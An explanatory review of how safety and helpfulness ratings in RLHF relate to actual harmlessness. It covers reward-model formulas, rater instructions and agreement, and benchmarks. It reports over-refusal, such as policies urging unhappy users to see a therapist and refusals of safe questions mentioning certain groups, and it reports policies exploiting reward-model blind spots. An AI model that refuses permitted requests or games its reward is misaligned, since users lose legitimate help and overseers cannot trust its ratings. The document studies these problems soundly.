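# How well safety and helpfulness ratings predict harmlessness in fine-tuned language models

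## What do safety and helpfulness ratings do in fine-tuning?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, compares two models' responses to the input "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

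Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and much of it relies on ratings of the model's answers by people or other models. A safety rating measures how well an answer avoids causing or enabling harm, and a helpfulness rating measures how well it serves what the user asked for. Developers use these ratings to train the model towards highly rated answers, and later cite high ratings as evidence that the finished model is harmless. The second use is doubtful because the model has by then been trained extensively to earn those same ratings.

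The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), predates the chatbots. Lambert traces its modern form to work from 2017 in which people compared stretches of play by a program learning Atari games. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to the language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same procedure. RLHF is now one stage among several. Developers also train heavily on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the result. No program can check for harm in general, so safety training still relies mostly on raters' judgement. The steps of RLHF have changed little since InstructGPT, and *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes much the same sequence as standard practice.

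### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks a model how to open a car when the keys are locked inside. The developer has already trained the model on thousands of good questions and answers (about 10,000 for InstructGPT, according to Lambert), so it replies with an answer instead of more questions. Because a language model chooses its words at random from a set of probabilities, it can produce two different answers to the same prompt. Answer A explains how to reach the lock from outside with simple tools. Answer B only recommends a locksmith. A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and a label recording the choice make up a preference pair.

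The rater is often a language model. The developer writes a grading prompt that contains instructions, the user's question and both answers, and asks the model for a verdict. Lambert says this method is popular because collecting preferences from people is expensive.

Nobody can read every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer trains a reward model to score answers in the raters' place. The reward model is usually a copy of the same fine-tuned language model with a different last layer, which outputs a single score for the answer instead of a word. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs of answers.

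### From comparisons to scores

The raters supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater would pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

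Training adjusts the reward model's scores until they fit the recorded choices. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and training corrects the scores more in the second case.

The gap between two scores measures how reliably raters prefer one answer, not how much worse the other one is. Most preference data record only which answer the rater chose, so a label that rejects a slightly rude answer looks the same as one that rejects instructions for making a poison. If raters are unanimous about both, the formula doesn't push the score for the poison instructions any lower. Meta tried to supply the missing information when training Llama 2 by adding a margin to the loss for pairs where the rater had a strong preference, but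 Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

The scale also has no zero. Scores of 102 and 101 give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, just as scores of 2 and 1 do. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, even if the amount differs between prompts, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. So if both sampled answers would help a car thief, the reward model can learn from the comparison which one is less bad, but not whether either is acceptable. In practice one network scores every prompt, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others and the scores are less arbitrary than the proof allows. Still, the loss doesn't require a threshold between safe and unsafe answers.

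### Training the policy

The language model under training is the policy. In reinforcement learning it writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity they maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

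where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the starting model's $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

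When $\beta$ is small, fine-tuning can turn an answer that three-quarters of raters prefer into one the model gives almost every time. Suppose the car prompt had only two possible answers, A and B, equally likely at the start, with scores of 2 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy writes A 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who would choose it. At $\beta = 0.1$ it writes A about 22,000 times for every B. Real training runs stop short of this optimum but move in the same direction. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of the method from Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set $\beta$ to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

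They also admit that they had "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, except that earlier work had done so, and they expected that punishing bad answers more heavily might improve the worst cases. Because the objective is an average over prompts, a policy can improve its average by gaining a little on thousands of harmless questions, even if it loses a lot on one dangerous question.

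Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it, noticed that one can read the solution of the penalised problem backwards. From a policy and its starting model one can recover the score that would have produced that policy: it is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves a loss written entirely in the policy's own probabilities:

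$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the answer that the rater chose, $y_r$ is the one that the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy learns from a fixed collection of preference pairs and generates no answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the formula still penalizes drift because it includes the starting model. Lambert, who lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained this way, stresses that DPO still fits a reward model, which is implicit in the policy. Raters' mistakes therefore affect the finished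 model under DPO too.

### Why safety and helpfulness came apart

The request about the locked car is a dual-use prompt, meaning that it has legitimate uses but a detailed answer could also help someone do harm. Answer A would get a driver stranded at night home, but it would be equally useful to a thief. Answer B is safe but close to useless to that driver. A rater asked only which answer is better must decide how much to worry about thieves, and the label does not record how the rater decided.

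Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Their raters compared answers for helpfulness in one set of conversations and for harmfulness in another. A reward model trained mainly on one quality and tested on the other did much worse than the 50% expected by chance, so it must have learned a pattern that favored the wrong answers in the other data. More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used Anthropic's comparisons to train three kinds of reward model, one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for both. Given a request about an email, the harmlessness model scored a refusal above an informative reply, apparently because it treated the request as a breach of privacy. The other two models scored the reply higher than the refusal, though the model trained on both gave the reply a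 lower score than the helpfulness model did.

A model trained only on safety ratings can score well by refusing to answer. Bai and colleagues thought that "I can't answer that" would probably be enough for a very good score on the prompts that their raters had written to provoke harm. Some of their early policies went further and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Over-refusal is the general name for declining a request that the model could have answered safely. To avoid it, developers want to train on both safety and helpfulness ratings, so they need to combine the two into one reward. They can rate the qualities separately and merge the scores with a formula, called a combination rule, or they can use a joint signal, a single score that depends on whether the same answer is both safe and helpful.

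### What a good rating leaves open

A model is harmless if its outputs do not cause or enable harm. A rating records a rater's judgment of one piece of text. The rater of the car answers does not know who is asking and will never learn what happened to the car. If the user owned the car, answer A did no harm and a low safety rating was wrong, but if the user was a thief, a high rating for the same answer was wrong. Over millions of conversations, a model also receives kinds of requests that no rater has seen.

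A rating can first diverge from harmlessness in the rater's judgement. A rater without medical training may approve a confident answer about drug doses that a pharmacist would reject. The reward model can then fail to reproduce even a sound judgement. On a question about American presidential elections, Bai and colleagues found that their reward models strongly preferred a fluent reply with false figures to a plain admission of ignorance. They suspected that the cause was unfamiliar text, since people had written both replies and the reward models had been trained only on text from language models.

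The rule for combining scores can do damage even when every individual score is right. If the rule adds them, an answer with a safety score of −1 and a helpfulness score of 4 beats an answer with 2 and 0, and the policy learns to give the unsafe one. Optimisation then makes any of these faults worse, because training pushes the policy towards high scores even where the reward model is wrong. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this exploitation of blind spots among the well-documented limitations of the method. Finally, errors can enter when the finished model is tested. The test prompts may be easier than what users send, or the rater that grades the model may share blind spots with the rater that trained it, in which case the test will miss the faults the model learned from those blind spots.

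A model that rates well for both safety and helpfulness may still give a harmful answer. Perhaps nothing it had learned marked the answer as dangerous, or perhaps it could recognise the danger but training had rewarded similar answers. In the first case, the model needs better information, although a more capable model might correct the problem without it. In the second, a more capable model could get better at earning the same reward, so the developer has to change the raters, the rule for combining their ratings or the way training uses them. Both explanations can apply at once, since the rater and the model may lack the same information. A developer can distinguish them to some extent by showing the model its own answer in a fresh conversation and asking whether it is harmful. If the model answers yes, missing information is a poor explanation.

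## What do human raters record when they judge safety and helpfulness?

A safety rating's meaning depends on the question the rater answered, and developers have asked different questions. Anthropic asked its workers which of two answers was more harmful. OpenAI asked for one overall ranking, in which harm counted differently for training than for testing. A group at Peking University had workers check each answer against a list of harms. The same pair of answers can get opposite labels depending on which instructions raters follow.

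### Anthropic's workers chose the more harmful answer

Bai and colleagues had workers compare model replies in two sets of conversations. For helpfulness, workers asked a model for advice or help with a task, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they did red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. In both sets, the conversation continued from the reply the worker picked. The core dataset has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from red-teaming. Workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because the researchers hoped a varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

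When workers pick the more harmful of two replies, a developer can reverse the label to get an ordinary preference pair in which the less harmful reply is preferred. But in the data Bai and colleagues collected, each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so after a turn or two the model had often started to cooperate. If the user wanted help with a robbery, the better of the next two replies might only be a vaguer plan. Bai and colleagues say that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. Their term for a model that gives such replies is a "hostage negotiator", which explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it.

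Without such examples, a flat refusal was about the best reply the policy could learn. Refusing is also easy, since it only requires recognising a harmful request. When the researchers tracked one policy's scores during training, its harmlessness score rose to the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness score stayed well within its range. They concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and that this was why early policies told any unhappy user to see a therapist. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem, but it didn't supply better replies to harmful requests.

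Bai and colleagues advise other developers to have workers choose the best reply instead. They had tried something similar, but workers trying to provoke harm found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply and often mislabelled the pairs. The interface also let workers record how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

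### What the "harmless" answers contained

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited this dataset. They read 400 red-teaming conversations to develop categories, then classified the replies that workers had chosen as less harmful in a random sample of 4,200 conversations, a tenth of the total. In only 11.8% did the model refuse for safety reasons or explain what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, the reply was harmless because the model had failed, by producing a string of symbols, repeating the question or saying that it did not understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, for example because they answered the request explicitly, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

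The auditors sorted the conversations themselves and judged each one once, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. They also accepted the workers' idea of a harmful request, which was sometimes strange. Alongside prompts about violent crime, they found a question about whether time flows only forwards and another about alphabet soup. Even so, the auditors would have to be wrong about a great many conversations for most of the "harmless" replies to be good ones.

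The auditors fine-tuned three small, older models with DPO to see what a model learns from such data. They chose models without extensive safety training so that any refusals would come from the dataset. They trained one version of each model on the helpfulness data alone and another on the full dataset. They tested each version on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that are likely to trigger a needless refusal.

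| Model | Safe prompts refused (helpfulness data only) | Safe prompts refused (full data) | Unsafe prompts refused (helpfulness data only) | Unsafe prompts refused (full data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.10% | 33.74% | 0.08% | 61.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.08% | 16.00% | 1.40% | 44.24% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.13% | 25.95% | 0.98% | 62.54% |

The models trained with the red-teaming data refused about half of the unsafe prompts, but also between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Some of these apparent refusals were probably expressions of confusion, because the auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they noticed that the models had become more likely to apologise for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. A model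 could easily learn to apologise this way from data in which 44.5% of the preferred replies were failures.

The models also refused more often when a question mentioned certain groups of people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming prompts, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness prompts. On safe questions about discrimination, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that mentioned "young" and 20% of those that mentioned "older". The auditors then removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. GPT-2's refusals fell from 34% to 23% on safe XSTest prompts, but also from 61% to 49% on unsafe ones, and Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. Identity terms explain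 some of the over-refusal in these models but not most of it. A larger model might depend less on single words, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current assistants refuse.

Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that half described over-refusal as an unavoidable result of making models safe, instead of tracing it to poor data or crude objectives. They object to this view. Their objection holds for the identity terms, since refusing a harmless question about Hispanic people protects nobody. But safety and helpfulness still conflict on dual-use prompts such as the one about the locked car.

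### OpenAI changed the instructions between training and testing

The InstructGPT project asked about 40 contractors to rank responses by overall quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that these labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Prioritizing harmlessness during training would have required OpenAI to decide when a model should refuse, which it left for later work. So during training, a labeller who followed the instructions would have preferred the directions for opening the car, but in the final evaluations might have preferred the locksmith answer.

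Under the evaluation instructions, labellers were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as therapy or medical and legal advice. Each labeller had to decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" meant.

The change of instructions helped testing because the final ratings did not simply repeat the standard that the policy had trained on. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, which is good evidence that people liked the answers. This preference is weak evidence that the answers were harmless, because the test prompts came from ordinary customers and few of them led to harmful answers. Most of the separate flags for harmful content came up too rarely to show a significant difference between models.

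Early in the project, OpenAI also asked labellers directly whether an output was "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph does harm in a customer's chat window, but a developer could use the same paragraph to train a filter for toxic language. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, including whether the answer denigrated a protected class, had sexual or violent content, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Labellers can answer these mostly from the text itself. However, these questions measure harmlessness less directly, since polite and accurate instructions for making a poison need not contain a slur, sex or violence.

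### Lists of harms and levels of severity

Comparisons alone don't show whether an answer is safe. So in *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues from Peking University had workers label each answer as safe or unsafe before comparing any. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Given a question about how to become a serial killer, they could rank a detailed reply as more helpful and a refusal as safer without deciding whether helpfulness or safety mattered more.

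*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later dataset from the same university, which extends the list to 19 categories and applies it to 265,000 question-answer pairs. Nine concern people directly: violence, physical harm, psychological harm, mental manipulation, human trafficking, insults, discrimination, sexual content and privacy violations. Five cover economic crime, white-collar crime, cybercrime, drugs and copyright. The other five are national security, public health, public order, environmental damage and animal abuse.

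Raters also assign each unsafe answer one of three severity levels. Minor harm has short-lived effects on individuals, who recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law, and either hurts individuals severely or has limited effects on a group, so professionals or the government have to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and takes national or international resources to repair. These levels record how bad the harm would be, which a preference label alone does not, but they don't record how likely the answer is to cause it. For example, directions for opening a locked car might count as moderate because car theft is a crime, even if nearly everyone who asks is locked out of their own car.

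The categories overlap. Labels for economic crime and white-collar crime correlate at 0.55, and insults often occur with discrimination. Ji and colleagues found that finer categories were harder to distinguish, and their annotators sometimes labeled similar answers differently. Such mistakes matter little to a developer who only needs to know whether an answer is unsafe, but they distort any count of harms by type.

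The list of harm categories also affects what raters look for. The 14 categories in *Safe RLHF* include misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, but none of Ji and colleagues' 19 categories mentions misinformation. Raters could still file a wrong drug dose under physical harm or public health, but they had no category that called for checking facts. A language model wrote 63.6% of the prompts from the researchers' guidelines and examples for each category, so raters mostly saw harms that were already on the list. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may not cover every harm.

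### How much one label is worth

Raters are more consistent when they judge the two qualities separately. Dai and colleagues report that workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When workers gave a single overall preference between answers from the same round of the project, agreement fell to 61.65%. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels themselves, and their approval rate was at least 90% for the separate ratings but below 80% for the overall preferences. With the car prompt, two workers may agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer, yet choose differently overall, which may explain the drop. Separate ratings keep this disagreement out of the labels, but the developer who writes the rule for combining the ratings still has to settle it.

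Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 66.53% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that the rate is the share of pairs on which two workers make the same choice, and that each worker independently picks the group's favoured answer with probability $p$. They agree when both pick it or both miss it, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

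For safety, $p$ is about 0.79, so roughly one label in five contradicts the group's preference. For the single overall judgement, $p$ is about 0.74, so about one label in four does. If three workers decided each safety label by majority vote, about 88% of those labels would match the group's preference.

Pairs vary in difficulty, but that calculation treats them all as equally hard. At the other extreme, workers could be unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, which would also produce an agreement rate of about 66.5%. Two-thirds of the labels would then be random, and taking a vote would not help because the group would have no overall preference on those pairs. A developer needs several labels for the same pair to tell careless mistakes from real disagreement.

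Anthropic's data probably contain some of both. Bai and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 examples. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Some of the workers' disagreements with the researchers were therefore probably individual slips, which tend to cancel out over thousands of labels.

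Errors that raters share do not cancel out, and a high agreement rate can hide them. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred replies with web links that did not work, which they could have checked by clicking. If every worker skips that check, they can agree perfectly and all be wrong. InstructGPT's figures also show that agreement is a poor measure of quality. The labellers who produced its training data had passed a screening test for sensitivity to harmful content, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that took no such test agreed 77.3% of the time.

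Quality control can raise agreement by making raters conform to the researchers. For *Safe RLHF*, a contractor selected 70 raters from about 200 candidates. All 70 had matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. The researchers then accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample from it. They did not aim for 100%, partly because that risked adding their own biases to the data. Ji and colleagues combined human and AI annotation and report better consistency than in an earlier dataset, but this could be because people deferred to the AI's verdict.

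The raters within each project were few and too similar for the results to show how much a rater's background matters. At one stage about 20 workers, all based in the United States, had produced around 80% of Anthropic's data. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI tested whether its results depended on particular labellers by dividing them into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. The drop is small, but all five groups had come through the same selection process, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls for work on broader groups of users. Anthropic picked its workers mainly for the quality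 of their writing, OpenAI for their handling of sensitive content, and the Peking researchers for their English and their match with the answer key, but none of these criteria would reliably select raters who could spot a wrong drug dose.

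## How accurately do reward models recognise harmful answers?

Researchers look for a reward model's mistakes by testing it on answers they have already ranked. In the simplest test, the model scores two answers to one prompt and is right if the better answer gets the higher score, so guessing succeeds half the time. Harder tests use several answers and count the model as right only if the best answer gets the highest score, so guessing among four succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model with a 90% chance of scoring the best answer above any one of three worse answers would put it first only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

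Both formats test only whether a reward model ranks two answers in the right order, so a correct ranking passes whether the gap between their scores is small or large.

### Three tests of safety

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, 450 of them about safety. For each safety prompt, the reward model must rank one answer that declines the request above three that comply. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct choice is a refusal that mentions infection and scarring. The best reward models get about 97% of the safety prompts right, but a program that always ranked refusals first would score 100% without recognising any harm.

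An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), had already closed this loophole by including safe prompts. It used 284 harmful prompts, such as a question about making a bomb, and 157 safe ones that only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. On the safe prompts, the reward model has to rank a full answer above a refusal. Always favouring refusals would therefore score at most 64%, while the best reward model in the study, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 95.7%.

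Liu and colleagues also wrote each answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. A comparison is easy when the better answer has the more elaborate style and hard when the worse one does. Across chat, mathematics, code and safety, the Skywork model was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons and 46.6% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Its high safety average suggests that style caused far fewer errors in safety comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models detect harmful content better than other faults. The answers in each safety pair may also be easier to tell apart because one refuses and the other complies.

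Harm from a factual error is much harder to spot. Another reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. When the researchers changed "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, the sentence scored 4.47, and a longer version with the same error scored 4.66. A wrong drug dose is this kind of error, but the safety pairs do not test for it. The Skywork model's accuracy dropped to 69.5% on the chat pairs, which do test for factual errors.

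The third benchmark, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), tests finer judgements about harm. It uses 1,021 harmful prompts in 12 categories, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A dozen language models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers on a five-point scale. Some pairs contain two harmless answers, one of which handles the request better. For example, a flat refusal may be the best reply to someone planning a violent crime, but a person thinking about self-harm also needs some care. The Skywork model that scored 95.7% on RM-Bench's safety pairs scored 75.9% on RMB's pairs of answers to harmful prompts.

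Noisy labels account for some of that drop. When people judged a sample of the pairs, they agreed with GPT-4's harmlessness labels 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.1% for pairs from the original RewardBench. A reward model that matched those people perfectly would therefore score only about 78%. Accuracy also varied by type of harm. The six leading models that Zhou and colleagues examined in detail did well on non-violent crime but were all weak on privacy and intellectual property. Their accuracy on sex-related prompts ranged from below chance to above 70%.

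### The trade-off among strong reward models

Zhou and colleagues ranked their ten best models once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57 (1 would mean identical rankings and −1 exactly opposite ones). Eurus-RM-7B, for instance, judged helpfulness correctly in 81.8% of pairs, among the best results, but harmlessness in only 69.3%. They also tested language models prompted to grade answers, and some of these gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety training.

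The correlation of −0.57 is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it appears. With ten models, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance. Choosing models for a high total score also produces some negative correlation, because a model that is weak at one task reaches the top ten only if it is strong at the other. The result also depends on the test format. For the ten models with the highest overall scores, the rank correlation calculated from the published accuracies is about −0.67 when the models pick the best of several answers, but about 0.08 when they compare pairs. Some reward models are clearly much better at one task than the other, but these figures don't show that being good at one makes a model worse at the other.

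### Do the scores predict how the policy behaves?

The test of a reward model that takes the least compute is best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. However, none of the seven sets of prompts tested safety; they tested abilities such as mathematics, coding and factual recall.

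Scores were much less closely related to policy quality when the researchers used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 out of 100 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring ones barely improved the policy, because their developers had built them from a different model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues say high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

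Other groups have found similar gaps between reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the policies trained with them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. The policy trained with one kept improving and the policy trained with the other collapsed, although the reward rose steadily in both runs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) attributes such differences mainly to how easily a policy can exploit the reward model, for example by writing longer answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that tests of how well reward models fit individual users' tastes had rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 with later results.

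These results concern general quality, and there is less evidence about harm. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models with better harmlessness scores tended to pick safer answers to adversarial requests from the AdvBench benchmark, but they used best-of-N sampling because reinforcement learning was slow and unstable. Liu and colleagues examined policies that another group had trained with PPO, using four reward models, and included two safety tests, XSTest and a hate speech test called ToxiGen. The pooled results for safety, mathematics and coding had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores (p = 0.07). There is therefore very little evidence that training with a reward model that has a better safety score produces a less harmful policy.

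### Training on helpfulness, harmlessness or both

A developer can train one reward model on both kinds of comparison or train two and combine their scores, as Meta did for Llama 2. Tanwar and Atanasova studied what one model loses by learning both. They trained their three kinds of reward model (helpfulness only, harmlessness only and both) from each of six small language models, three each from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and repeated every run with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models. The table shows how often, on average, each kind ranked the right answer first in four sets of pairs from the original RewardBench.

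| Training data | Dangerous requests (refusal is right) | Offensive requests (refusal is right) | XSTest (refusal is right) | XSTest (answer is right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 95.78% | 99.00% | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 0.22% | 18.67% | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 41.56% | 87.00% | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The harmlessness-only models did very well on XSTest's unsafe prompts, but they also ranked the refusal first on about 94% of its safe prompts. They averaged 52% across the two sets, barely better than guessing. The helpfulness-only models averaged 51% because they tended to favour answering over refusing. Only the models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness learned to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, and they averaged 75%.

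Joint training also had drawbacks. The jointly trained models still ranked refusals first for 87% of offensive requests, but for only 42% of dangerous ones. Offensive requests may be easier to recognise because they often contain ugly words, whereas a dangerous request can look like any other request for instructions. Even when the jointly trained models were right, they scored the two answers closer together than the specialised models did.

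Tanwar and Atanasova measure the overall cost with a quantity called behavioural retention:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Retention is the share of test items that the jointly trained reward model got right, out of those that the helpfulness-only model, the harmlessness-only model or both got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. It was high for ordinary instructions (up to 0.96) and refusals of offensive requests (0.87), and lowest (about 0.24) on adversarial tests in which the worse answer is superficially helpful.

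Retention exaggerates the loss because one specialised model usually favours refusing and the other answering, so the bias of one or the other gives the right result on almost any safety prompt. A single model could match that pair only by distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The retention figures are also close to the jointly trained models' accuracy, which was 61% on harmlessness items and 50% on helpfulness items. If these models' successes were unrelated to those of the specialised models, retention would roughly equal accuracy.

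The results on adversarial helpfulness tests have a similar weakness. The harmlessness-only models did far better on these tests than the helpfulness-only models, scoring 74% against 23% on one set, and Tanwar and Atanasova infer that harmlessness training makes reward models harder to fool. But on one set of ordinary instructions, the harmlessness-only models picked the better answer only 16% of the time. A general tendency to give low scores to answers that look helpful would explain both results.

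### What happens inside these reward models

To find out how the two objectives interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons (the small computing units inside a network) in each reward model that had the highest average activity on the data for that model's objective. They then set those neurons to zero (ablation) and repeated the tests.

Ablating the selected neurons lowered the harmlessness-only models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, ablation lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The neurons therefore improved accuracy on one objective and reduced it on the other. On XSTest, ablation lowered the harmlessness-only models' accuracy by 27 points on prompts that should be refused and raised it by 27 points on prompts that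 should be answered, so their average stayed at 52%. The neurons therefore seem to have made the models favour refusals in general, with little ability to recognise harm.

The neurons selected for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. Random selection from the same layers would have given 30%. Zeroing the shared neurons in the jointly trained models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing those selected for only one objective lowered scores by about a point or less. The comparison is somewhat uneven because, at 50% overlap, the shared group is twice as large as either of the others.

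Tanwar and Atanasova then copied activity from each specialised model into the shared neurons of the jointly trained model. They gave a task +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the same neurons apparently do conflicting things in the two specialised models. The average on helpfulness tasks was close to zero (−0.039), which gives little sign of conflict.

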